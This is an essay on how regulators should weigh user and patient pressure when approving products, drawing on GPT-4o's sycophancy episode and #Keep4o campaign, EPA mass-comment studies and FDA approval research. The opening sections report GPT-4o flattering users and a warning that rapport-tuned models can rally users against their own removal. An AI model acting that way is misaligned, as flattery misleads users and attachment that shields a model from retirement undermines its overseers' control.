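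When the company tested the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It went with the users' ratings over the experts' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

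OpenAI had used users' approval first to train the model and then to test it. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well on a test that counts them, so the test was a poor check on the training. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People rate an answer when they read it, before they have acted on it, so someone whose bad plan has just been praised enthusiastically has no reason yet to mark the answer down.

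Users also helped expose the fault. After the update came out, people on X and Reddit baited the model with absurd questions. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Because anyone could read that exchange and try the same question, this one user's example was better evidence of the problem than the average rating from the whole test group.

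### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days chief executive Sam Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and restored the model for paying customers (Willison 2025). This was not mobilized user pressure, since OpenAI had not asked anyone to write and no regulator was involved. But researchers have studied these users' testimony closely, and it contains the same mixture of evidence that a regulator would receive.

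In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user called it "my partner in my creative business", and another wrote, "He's my everything." The posts came from 381 accounts, and Lai warns that they may not represent the many users who said nothing in public.

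In a larger study with a similar weakness, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts published by 6,270 accounts up to March 2026, or about ten per account. Among posts clear enough to analyze, only 40% gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. Of those, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 29% cited users' rights. A language model sorted the posts into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

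People disagreed sharply about users' attachment to GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that "getting rid of it is evil", The Decoder reported. Altman said in October 2025 that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want. The technology blog Daring Fireball wrote of the most attached users in *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), "These people need help, and that help isn't going to come from a chatbot." By February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. A victims' group, the Human Line Project, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots,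 most of them involving GPT-4o.

Estrella is the best witness to what happened to him that night. But his account cannot show whether the model prevented more suicides than it contributed to, and neither can the 300 cases. A campaign to keep the model can draw on people who credit it with saving them, and a victims' group hears from those who were harmed. Neither source shows how many people in similar distress used the model and were neither saved nor harmed by it. Estimating the overall effect would require following a large group of users and comparing them with similar people who used something else.

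Many protesters also claimed that newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted that no published study had yet measured such claims, and set out to do so. It also cited one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. In that case, the product under review would be producing part of the testimony in its favor. This is a reason to check users' claims independently, but not to assume they are false, since people also defend many things that are good for them.

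On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used the protesters' feedback to make newer models warmer and easier to customize. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that company officials had privately found the model's harmful effects hard to contain. Supporters disputed the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT had steered people to GPT-5 by default and free users could not select GPT-4o. Usage does depend on what a company lets people choose, but the figure is still evidence that most paying users were content to move on.

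OpenAI went ahead with removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build substitutes. By October 2026 one petition had 23,930 signatures, and campaigners who had once demanded the model's return were asking OpenAI to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or at least not to delete them. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that OpenAI had not replied. Software developers, who access the model by a separate route, are due to lose it on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026). The campaign won users six more months with GPT-4o and some influence over the models that replaced it.

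### How the FDA measures what patients will accept

Speakers at a drug hearing choose to come, whereas researchers running a preference study choose the respondents and ask them all comparable questions. Since 2016, FDA guidance has invited makers of medical devices to submit such studies, which measure how patients value the benefits, risks and other features of alternative treatments. The studies are voluntary, and the FDA must still find that the device is safe and effective. The guidance calls for a sample that represents the patients who would use the device, including their differing views. Researchers should explain risks in terms that respondents understand, and check that they understood.

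A common method is the discrete-choice experiment. In one FDA-sponsored experiment, more than 500 American adults with obesity chose between pairs of imaginary weight-loss devices. The devices differed in how much weight patients would lose, how long the loss would last, the side effects and the risk of death. Researchers used the choices to calculate the smallest weight loss for which patients would accept a given risk.

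In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that curbs appetite by blocking nerve signals between the stomach and the brain. In its main trial, patients with the working device lost 8.5% more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the trial's 10% target. A patient survey helped the FDA judge whether this benefit was worth having. The agency cited it as evidence that some patients would accept the device's risks for that amount of weight loss. The FDA might have approved the device without the survey, but the survey gave it a better account of patients' wishes than letters from people who wanted the implant would have.

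### Designing a preference study for AI users

A similar study of driver assistance would begin with a random sample of people who have bought or tried the software, including those who stopped using it. Researchers would add drivers who might buy it and a separate sample of cyclists and pedestrians. The company could supply its customer list but should not choose the participants or write the questions.

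Each respondent would see perhaps ten pairs of imaginary systems and pick one from each pair or choose to drive without either. The systems would differ in where drivers could take their hands off the wheel, how often the car braked for no reason, how strictly it watched the driver, and how many serious injuries it caused each year inside and outside the car. A statistical model gives each feature a weight and adds the weights to get a value, *V*, for each system. When respondents choose between systems A and B, the model puts the probability of choosing A at e^(*V*A) ÷ (e^(*V*A) + e^(*V*B)). Researchers then find the weights that best fit respondents' choices.

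Suppose hands-free driving in cities gets a weight of 0.6, and each extra serious injury per 100,000 drivers a year gets a weight of −0.2. Drivers would then accept, on average, up to three extra serious injuries per 100,000 a year (0.6 ÷ 0.2) in return for the feature. But an average can hide disagreement. If half the drivers would accept six and the other half none, the regulator should not switch the feature on for everyone by default.

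Some questions should check whether respondents are answering carefully. One might ask them to choose between two systems when one is better in every respect, and another might repeat an earlier choice. Researchers should publish the results both with and without the people who fail these checks, because dropping them could make the sample less representative. Even a perfect study would only show which risks people accept, and regulators would still need tests and crash records to measure the size of those risks. Drivers' willingness to accept injuries to cyclists would not entitle them to impose those injuries, but comparing their answers with cyclists' answers would show how far apart the two groups are.

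GPT-4o shows why a study of chatbot users needs further precautions. Respondents should compare conversations without knowing which model produced them, and judge the advice again some weeks later, after they have had time to act on it. Researchers should measure outcomes such as sleep or time spent with friends separately from satisfaction, since a sycophantic model could raise satisfaction while making those outcomes worse. They should also include people new to the chatbot, because a favorite model may have shaped the tastes of people who have used it daily for a year.

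### Whether this silences the people who know the product best

Users may reasonably object that concerns about selection and sample size give officials a respectable excuse to ignore them. Wu argues that users' experience reveals effects that appear only after a model's release, and that companies should consider that experience when they change or retire a model. The history of GPT-4o partly supports this, since users noticed what they had lost when the model disappeared, and OpenAI changed later models in response. 量子位, citing *Forbes*, reported that some autistic users had relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put their thoughts into words. An official who dismissed these users as "attached" would miss a practical use of the product that a standard test might never examine.

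Regulators can consider everyone's testimony while judging each claim by what the writer could have observed. A single letter about a braking fault can justify a test drive. Ten thousand letters saying that the software is safer than a human driver deserve little more weight than one such letter, because none of the writers could have seen enough crashes to know. Counting letters would drown out other people who know the product well, including drivers who stopped using it and cyclists it nearly hit.

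The objection is strongest for small groups. A survey of 1,000 drivers might include only two or three people with a painful shoulder who can still drive only because of the software, and their answers would barely affect the average. Officials should find these people and interview them at length. They can then ask doctors or rehabilitation clinics how common the condition is, as in the wristband example.

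## How far mass comments change agency rules

The best evidence on whether large numbers of messages sway officials comes from rulemaking by US federal agencies. An agency publishes its proposed rule, the comments it receives and the final text, so researchers can compare what people asked for with what changed. They can seldom make that comparison with approval files.

### Why the law asks for reasons

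The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that an agency must repeat this process to change the rule, and that people who believe it broke the procedure can ask a court to review its action. According to the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favors free markets, judges also expect agencies to respond to comments to show that their decisions are not arbitrary.

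A court reviewing a rule looks at how the agency dealt with facts and arguments. Suppose an engineer writes that a proposed test cannot detect the pollutant it is meant to measure, and 100,000 people write that they want clean air. If the agency ignores the engineer, a court may strike down the rule. Even if the agency agrees with all 100,000 letters, it still has to work out where to set the limit.

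The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, told several campaigns that a rough count of letters for and against may indicate public interest in a topic, but that it must decide "on the facts and the law". *Policy Influence*, an online chapter by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, quotes the reply.

The Act lets agencies skip public comment for "good cause" and for certain kinds of rules. *Access Denied* (Minovi 2025), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined roughly 600 final rules that six agencies issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration and found that the agencies had bypassed public comment on 182 of them. Some of those exemptions were probably lawful, but studies of comments provide no evidence about rules issued without a comment period. One example is the Department of Energy's repeal of a rule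 on water flow from showerheads, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*.

### Form letters compared with other comments

A mass comment campaign is a set of identical or nearly identical comments on a proposed rule, sponsored by an organization and sent by its supporters. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, studied 1,049 such campaigns on 22 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked on between 2012 and 2017. They compared the campaigns with other comments, asking whether the EPA referred to each in its published responses and whether the final rule changed as the commenters wanted.

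The researchers coded five features of each rule: whom it covered, which substances or activities it covered, how strict its standards were, when people had to comply, and what they had to monitor and report. For each feature, they compared the direction a comment requested with the direction the EPA moved. If a comment asked for a stricter standard and an earlier deadline, and the EPA tightened the standard but postponed the deadline, the comment matched only on the standard.

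The EPA cited campaigns, but at a lower rate than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match what commenters had requested, especially when the requests came from campaigns. Balla and colleagues attribute the pattern to the law, because form letters usually contain little of the "relevant matter" that the Act tells agencies to consider.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) summarizes an earlier working version of the study, which covered 21 rules and compared 720 campaigns with 417 group comments that companies and other organizations wrote themselves. The EPA acknowledged about four in five of each, but it cited each group comment 14 times on average and each campaign three times. Requested changes matched the final rule in 42% of comparisons for group comments and 26% for campaigns.

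Length partly explains the difference in citations. The EPA cited longer comments more often, and campaign letters averaged 223 words, while one consumer group's comment on a power-plant rule ran to 16 pages. The difference in matches is harder to explain. The working version found no general trend toward softer rules, and 18 of the 21 rules changed in several directions at once. Such a trend would have produced more matches for companies, which mostly asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, than for advocates of regulation, most of whose campaigns asked for stricter rules.

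Even detailed comments often lead to only small changes. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies changed the text more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance. They answered legal objections at length but rarely changed policy because of them.

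### Coalitions with and without campaigns

Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organization often sends both. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a long comment while its digital team collects letters in support of the same demands. To find out whether the letters helped, a researcher has to compare the lawyers' success on rules where the club ran a campaign and rules where it did not.

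Counting each organization's letters separately also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Balla and colleagues' sample contains nearly 50 campaigns per rule, but according to *Policy Influence*, an EPA rule rarely draws campaigns from more than two or three coalitions. If 40 allied groups make the same demand and lose, a count by organization records their single defeat as 40.

*Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking* (Judge-Lord, 2021) uses the coalition as its unit of analysis. The study drew a random sample of 31 rules with mass comment campaigns and added 45 rules on which the same organizations had commented without a campaign. Research assistants read what each organization had requested and compared the draft rule with the final one. They scored the organization's success from −2, if the rule moved in the opposite direction, to 2, if the agency met most of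 its requests. A coalition counted as having run a campaign if it mobilized at least 100 form letters.

Fifteen environmental groups gathered about 944,000 comments on a 2015 rule about which waters the Clean Water Act protects. They got some of what they wanted, for a score of 1. Three environmental groups that commented on a rule about fine-particle pollution also scored 1, without running a campaign.

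Across the sample, Judge-Lord found little sign that campaigns directly improved a coalition's results. He adjusted for the coalition's size, its position on the proposal, the agency and the president. With these adjustments, private-interest coalitions, mostly led by businesses, scored 0.36 points higher with a campaign than without one. The sample is small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.0, and campaigns may have done nothing for these coalitions or helped them considerably. Public-interest coalitions, such as those of environmental groups, scored about 0.9 points lower when they campaigned.

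The result for businesses is more relevant to campaigns by AI companies, but it rests on very few cases. Of the 256 coalitions in *Policy Influence*, only 11 were private-interest coalitions with a campaign. One very large coalition of payday lenders, which make short-term loans, mobilized over a million comments against a rule during the Obama administration. The lenders made the rule somewhat less strict but did not stop it.

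### The route through Congress

A campaign can also affect an agency through politicians. Many campaigns collect signers' ZIP codes so they can forward the comments to the right members of Congress, who can write to the agency, hold hearings or change the law.

*Policy Influence* gives an example from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which proposed rules in the early 2000s to let people refuse telemarketing calls. FTC officials had expected the industry's allies in Congress to block the plan. Thousands of people, encouraged by consumer groups, wrote in support, and officials said this "scared off" those allies. The following year Congress wrote the FTC's authority into law. But when the FTC tried to regulate funeral homes and used-car dealers, members of Congress discovered how many undertakers and dealers worked in their districts and made the agency back down.

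The statistical evidence that campaigns influence rules through legislators is weaker than the anecdotes. In the 2021 dissertation, private-interest coalitions that campaigned had about twice as many supportive legislators as those that did not, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. Organizations that lobbied on several rules did slightly better when more legislators backed their coalition. Each additional legislator was associated with a gain of 0.019 points on the five-point scale, so a one-point gain would correspond to more than 50 additional legislators. In the online version, this estimate is slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. Neither version reports a significant effect for the whole route from campaign to legislators to outcome.

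In the dissertation's concluding chapter, Judge-Lord still considers this the most likely way for campaigns to influence rules. The FTC cases show that campaigns can succeed this way, but the regressions do not show that this happens often.

Judge-Lord writes that legislators disproportionately align with private-interest coalitions, whereas public-interest groups run most campaigns. An environmental group's letters would then often reach politicians who already support its opponents, while a company's letters would more often reach politicians who agree with it and can tell the agency that they speak for their constituents rather than the company. If so, the average result of past campaigns would understate what a company's campaign for AI approval can achieve.

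This argument is plausible, but Judge-Lord's own regression gives it little support. Among otherwise similar coalitions that did not campaign, public-interest coalitions had about two and a half times as many supportive legislators as private-interest ones. The public record may miss some support for business. *Conclusion* points out that legislators who want to keep a request out of the record can contact another office, such as the department secretary's.

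### Why success rates can mislead

Organizations choose when to campaign, and that choice can hide the effect of their campaigns. Suppose an environmental group comments on 200 rules. Without a campaign, it would win 60% of the time on the 100 rules where the agency is sympathetic and 20% of the time on the 100 where the agency is hostile. A campaign raises its chances by ten percentage points either way. If the group campaigns on 20 of the rules where the agency is sympathetic and 80 of those where it is hostile, it wins 38% of the time with a campaign and 52% without. Its campaigns appear to lower its success rate, even though each one improved its chances.

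Campaigns can look more effective than they are if a company campaigns mostly when it expects to win. Suppose a company faces 100 easy rules and 100 hard ones, and wins on 60% of the easy rules and 20% of the hard ones whether or not it campaigns. If it campaigns on 80 of the easy rules and 20 of the hard ones, it wins 52 times out of 100 with a campaign and 28 times out of 100 without.

Judge-Lord suspects both things happen. Public-interest groups sometimes run campaigns they expect to lose, because these also bring in donors and contacts for the next dispute. Businesses have less reason to pay for a campaign that will probably fail. The public-interest groups' poor results came largely from losses during the first Trump administration. Comparing each organization's results across several rules controls for lasting advantages, such as wealth, but not for its choice of which rules to campaign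 on.

A coalition can also get what it asked for without having influenced anyone. In Judge-Lord's main model, coalitions that supported the agency's proposal scored 1.27 points higher than those that opposed it, a much bigger difference than any campaign made. Agencies often finalize a proposal unchanged, and its supporters then succeed even if nobody reads their comments. The comparison can also miss influence, because an agency that expects protests may soften its draft before publishing it, and the coding starts only with the published draft.

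The campaigns in these studies also differ from AI companies' campaigns. *Public Pressure*, another chapter of Judge-Lord's study, found that just 100 advocacy organizations mobilized over 80% of public comments. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, campaigned on about 0.3% of the rules it lobbied on, while Pew Charitable Trusts campaigned on 5%. Campaigns that gave a deceptive impression of public support were rare, and nearly all responded to a large public-interest campaign. Tesla and Waymo, by contrast, mobilized people to get their own products onto the road.

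### Studies from 2026

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reports that Alexander Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment to explain why it rejected the suggestion. The difference between 14 citations and three in the working version of the EPA study is therefore weak evidence of influence.

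In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided 29 proposed EPA rules into 12,243 obligations, such as a single deadline or reporting duty, and used a language model to match comments to each one. The EPA revised 69% of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. But most of the obligations it revised had drawn no comments.

Much of the gap may come from differences between rules, since a controversial rule can attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons. Within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times higher for the heavily discussed obligations, but the plausible range of 0.83 to 2.87 includes 1, which would mean no difference. About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to clusters of near-identical letters. The overall gap remained when Fan and Yao counted each cluster only once, so duplicate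 letters alone do not explain it.

Fan and Yao also checked whether it mattered which side commenters took. An agency that followed the majority would revise the obligations people oppose and keep those they support. The EPA revised 62% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could be due to chance. Some obligations had both opponents and supporters, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, the result fits an agency that treats comments as a sign that a provision needs another look, not one that counts them as votes.

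*DOCKET* (2026) comes closer to separating influence from agreement by looking for wording that an agency borrowed. A language model compared 1,000 comments with the matching provisions of proposed and final rules. In 13.8% of cases, the final rule used specific phrasing from the comment that had not been in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the comment's concern in its own words, and in 35.4% it rejected the suggestion. All the provisions in this sample were new or had changed, so the share of borrowed wording is probably lower among comments in general. The method also detects influence more easily when lawyers propose exact text than when people send form letters such as "please approve this", which contain no wording for an agency to borrow.

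Comments may have effects that comparing drafts cannot detect. *How Public Participation Shapes Policy Outcomes in the Supreme Court* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes Judge-Lord's ongoing study of Supreme Court cases from 1980 to 2024. The preliminary findings suggest that rules are more likely to survive a challenge when a wide range of people and groups took part in making them. An agency might therefore have a practical reason to welcome broad participation even if it doesn't change the text. But these rules may survive because they are better, and the project has not yet ruled that out.

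None of these studies separately examines campaigns in which a company mobilizes its own customers, and none assigns campaigns at random. They do more to improve how changes in a rule are measured than to explain why the rule changed.

### What carries over to approving one product

Agencies mostly resist mass letters that contain no evidence, and technical staff who approve products probably do too. A vehicle authority has to find that a system is safe, just as the EPA has to justify a pollution limit, and thousands of people repeating a company's request don't help answer either technical question. Agencies do sometimes take up specific points, so the rare letter that contains a new fact is worth reading.

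Judge-Lord's unit of analysis is also useful for studying approvals, because customers' letters are only one part of a company's effort. A good test of the letters' effect would compare applications from the same company to the same authority, some with a campaign and some without. This is possible in principle because carmakers apply to RDW repeatedly, but few of their applications attract a campaign.

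Support from other organizations may help a company more than extra letters would. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that agencies are especially likely to change their rules in response to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. Waymo and Cruise had this kind of support in San Francisco. An official who discounts form letters could still give too much weight to a varied list of signers, particularly if the company recruited all of them.

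Users can influence AI approvals through politicians only where politicians have some power over the decision, as ministers do over the European vote on Tesla's software. An authority with its own budget and fixed terms for its leaders would be harder to influence this way.

The size of any effect found in rulemaking does not carry over to AI approvals. A rule can contain hundreds of provisions, and a campaign can win some and lose others, while an approval has fewer parts. The approving authority may not have to publish or answer the letters it receives. A director who gives in to a campaign against a proposed rule has to offer reasons that a court can review, but one who gives in during a closed approval may leave no record of it.

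The largest gap in the evidence is whether mass comments delay rules. Judge-Lord's coding prioritized changes in a rule's text over changes in its timing. According to *Policy Influence*, an earlier study of whether the number of comments affects how long a rule takes covered only nine rules and found no general pattern. A company waiting to sell its product may care much more about getting a decision three months sooner than about the wording of a condition of approval.

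## How far patient groups change the timing of drug approvals

Drug approvals offer better evidence on timing than rulemaking does, because the FDA decides on one product at a time and researchers can count the months between application and approval. Patients have organized for decades to shorten that wait. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, has studied for many years whether they succeed.

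### Waiting as a choice

In Carpenter's account, a regulator reviewing a drug repeatedly chooses between approving it and learning more. Further study may reveal a danger, but it also keeps the drug's benefits from the public and exposes the agency to criticism. The term "waiting cost" covers both consequences of delay.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a patient campaign can speed up an approval. A regulator will approve a drug unless it finds evidence of harm, and there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmful. Another month of study would expose a harmful drug 30% of the time, and approving a harmful drug would cause a loss of 100. The extra month would therefore prevent an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.30 × 100, or 3. The regulator should wait if a month's delay causes a loss of 2, but should approve at once if a campaign raises that loss to 4, even though the evidence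 about the drug's safety has not changed.

Without the campaign, the regulator would study the drug for two months. If it found no harm in the first month, the chance that the drug is harmful would fall to about 7%, and a second month would be worth about 2.2, still slightly more than it costs. After a second month without finding harm, the chance would be about 5%. A third month would be worth only 1.5, so the regulator would approve the drug. Out of 1,000 such drugs, 100 would be harmful, and two months of study would catch 51 of them. With the campaign, those 51 would reach patients, but patients would also get the 900 harmless drugs two months sooner.

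Whether the campaign distorts the decision depends on why the regulator now gives more weight to delay. Patients' letters might show that people with the disease are deteriorating faster than the file indicated. In that case there is no distortion, because the harm from delay is in fact 4 and the regulator would have acted the same way if a hospital's statistics had shown this. But if patients lose no more than before, and the extra 2 is the director's fear of hostile headlines, the decision is distorted.

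The increase can also come partly from a real loss to patients and partly from criticism of the regulator. If 0.5 of it is a real loss, the true harm from delay is 2.5, and the regulator should still have waited. If 1.5 of it is real, the true harm is 3.5, and the regulator would have approved even without the criticism. No agency records the two amounts separately, so anyone reviewing such a decision has to estimate them from what officials knew about the patients at the time.

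*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a fuller version in continuous time. The regulator watches harm accumulate in trials, and the total observed by time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *µt* + *σz*(*t*). Here *µ* is the drug's true danger, the rate at which it harms people, and *σz*(*t*) is random noise, which makes *µ* harder to estimate when *σ* is large. The regulator starts with a rough estimate of *µ* and revises it as results arrive. The estimate becomes steadily more precise, so the regulator learns less from each additional month.

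The regulator gains a political benefit, *A*, from approving the drug. This benefit is larger when more people have the disease and when more citizens press for a treatment on each patient's behalf. By delaying approval, the regulator loses *δA* per unit of time, where *δ* is the rate at which it discounts the future. If *A* is 100 and *δ* is 2% a month, it loses 2 from a month's delay. If patients organize well enough to double *A*, it loses 4.

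The regulator approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls to a threshold. This threshold starts well below *δA* because the regulator still has much to learn, and it rises toward *δA* as uncertainty shrinks. Carpenter proves that a larger payoff shortens the expected review of drugs that eventually gain approval. Given enough time, the regulator approves any drug whose danger is below *δA*, so stronger pressure also leads it to approve some drugs that it would otherwise never have approved.

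Carpenter assumes that recalling a bad drug would not undo the embarrassment of having approved it, so approval is irreversible for the agency's reputation. This makes waiting more valuable. A regulator that can approve a product for a small area first, or switch off one feature later, loses less from a mistake and has less reason to wait.

### What Carpenter found in the FDA's records

Carpenter's 2002 study covered 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were faster when the richest group representing people with the disease had more money, and when the disease received more news coverage. Having many groups helped less, possibly because small groups find it hard to coordinate, as Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) note in their literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. Media coverage and the prominence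 of the disease mattered more than elected officials did. In rulemaking, by contrast, Judge-Lord thinks campaigns are most likely to have influence through Congress.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), Carpenter illustrated the findings by comparing asthma with arthritis. Asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays in the United States, yet the FDA took longer to approve asthma drugs. Carpenter attributed the difference to the patients, since people with asthma tended to be younger and poorer, while people with arthritis were older, wealthier and more active in politics. "The better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results," he said. This comparison does not test the theory, because the two diseases differ in many ways besides their patients' politics.

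The same study found that the FDA tended to approve drugs sooner when they treated diseases that keep patients in hospital longer, which Carpenter called reassuring. An agency that cared only about pressure would have no reason to favor these drugs. He also argued that market size alone doesn't determine how quickly the FDA approves a drug, because if it did, the agency would have approved Viagra at least 20 times faster than Gleevec, a breakthrough treatment for a rare leukemia.

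Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) measured patients' political strength indirectly in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* They took the budgets and memberships of disease groups from a national directory of associations, and counted stories about each disease in *The Washington Post* and on broadcast news. They used the coverage at the time the company submitted the drug, so news of the approval could not have inflated the count.

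A large budget shows that a patient group could apply pressure, but not whether it asked for a particular drug. Rich groups may also get faster reviews for reasons other than pressure, since they can pay for research and help recruit patients for trials, and a better trial strengthens a company's application. News coverage may reflect medical need as well as lobbying. Adjusting for death rates and the number of patients removes some of these differences, but not differences in the quality of each drug's evidence. The 2002 study is reasonable evidence that organized patients get faster reviews on average, but weak evidence about what any one campaign achieves.

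### The first drug for a disease

If pressure speeds up reviews, the first drug for a disease should benefit most, because fewer patients will press for the next one once they have a treatment. AIDS drugs roughly fit this pattern. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues describe how fundraising and political pressure waned after the FDA approved AZT, the first of these drugs, in 1987, and how several later drugs took longer to review although they were arguably better.

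A 2010 study by Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues found the same pattern across many diseases. Forrest and colleagues report that the strength of advocacy groups and media attention helped explain how much faster the first drugs were approved, but the size and experience of the companies did not. This evidence is more persuasive than the link between group wealth and approval speed because it matches a more specific prediction of the theory.

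Medical need could still explain much of the pattern. The first treatment for a disease usually does more good than the fifth, so even an agency that ignored press coverage would have reason to approve it faster. In the model, approving the first drug reduces both the criticism of further delay and the real loss from it. The finding about advocacy groups suggests that need is not the whole explanation, but it does not show how much of the pattern is due to pressure.

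Larger companies also got faster approvals. Carpenter and colleagues examined 766 drugs to test whether political influence explained this, but found no consistent support for that explanation in lobbying budgets or in whether a company was American. Up to 70% of the large companies' advantage came from the FDA's familiarity with them and from their being early with drugs for diseases whose patients were pressing for treatment. An increase in familiarity from one previous submission to 30 was associated with a review 15 to 18 months shorter.

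The paper adds that large companies may be better at aiming their drugs at well-organized patients. A company that does this benefits from patient pressure without prompting anyone. An official who looked only for company emails and form letters would miss this advantage.

### More staff as another explanation

The FDA's reviews also became faster because it hired more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. That rate cannot have held indefinitely, because the FDA's drug center grew by about 1,350 people between 1981 and 2005, which would have cut almost 45 months from reviews that averaged about 30 months in the 1980s.

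Much of the hiring followed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews and the FDA commits to deadlines. Researchers disagree about why reviews then became faster. Carpenter and his co-authors credited the extra staff and concluded that public money would have worked nearly as well. In a 2004 study, Mary Olson found that the fees shortened the average review by 34%, independently of the increase in resources.

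According to Olson (2002), complaints about delay from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led to the political effort behind the law that gave the FDA money for reviewers. If so, patient pressure affected approval times partly through staffing, and a researcher who compares drugs after adjusting for staff numbers will miss that part of the effect.

This route also affects other patients differently. Extra reviewers can shorten the wait for everyone, including people with asthma. But if a campaign persuades an agency to move one file to the front of the queue, people waiting for another drug will wait longer, and that delay will not appear in the file of the drug that moved up.

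### What the 2026 review found

Forrest and colleagues searched for every empirical study published from 1990 to 2025 on what influences FDA drug approvals apart from clinical evidence. They screened 10,226 records and kept 15 studies. Carpenter led five of these and Olson three, and studies by the same team sometimes used overlapping sets of drugs, so agreement among the 15 is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

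The findings were mixed. Olson found that larger companies got faster reviews before the user fees began, while Carpenter found that company characteristics had little or no influence. The most consistent result was that the FDA usually follows its advisory committees, panels of outside experts that vote on some drugs. Forrest and colleagues considered the evidence on outside pressure more limited and concluded only that such pressure may affect review times. Much of that evidence comes from Carpenter, though Lavertu and Weimer independently found in 2011 that interest groups' activity and the prominence of a disease helped predict when the FDA decided.

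Ten of the 15 studies, including every one published before 2014, used speed as their main outcome. The reviewers found no study testing whether any of several suspected influences, such as officials' moves between the FDA and the industry, affected either speed or approval. They listed lobbying of Congress among these influences, but *Pushing for speed or scope?* (2019), which is not among their 15 studies, examines companies' lobbying over drug reviews. They acknowledge that they may have missed some studies because one person did most of the screening.

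Forrest and colleagues warn that the shortage of evidence does not prove that pressure has no effect. Such influence is hard to observe, and the FDA publishes little of its reasoning. The shortage also doesn't support the claim, common after a controversial approval, that everyone knows the agency gives way to patients.

### Why speed does not measure quality

A drug review can be short because the drug is plainly good, because the agency has hired more staff, or because someone skipped a question that needed an answer. The decision becomes worse only in the last case, but researchers can't distinguish the three by review time alone. They also can't tell whether patients gained from the speed. Patients benefit more from getting a drug six months early if it works, but if it is useless, they spend six more months paying for it and having side effects.

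*Pushing for speed or scope?* found that when companies lobbied for a faster review, the FDA approved their drugs for narrower use, and that lobbying for broader use led to longer reviews. Measuring only review time would make lobbying for speed look like a success and lobbying for scope look like a failure, even though each company may have got what it most wanted.

Most of these studies also measure time only from when the company submits its application. Clinical trials have traditionally taken more than half of a drug's time to market, and the FDA can influence their pace and ask for particular tests. If patients persuade the agency to accept a smaller trial, the formal review might take as long as before. The studies would then show no effect, even though the pressure had changed the evidence the FDA based its decision on.

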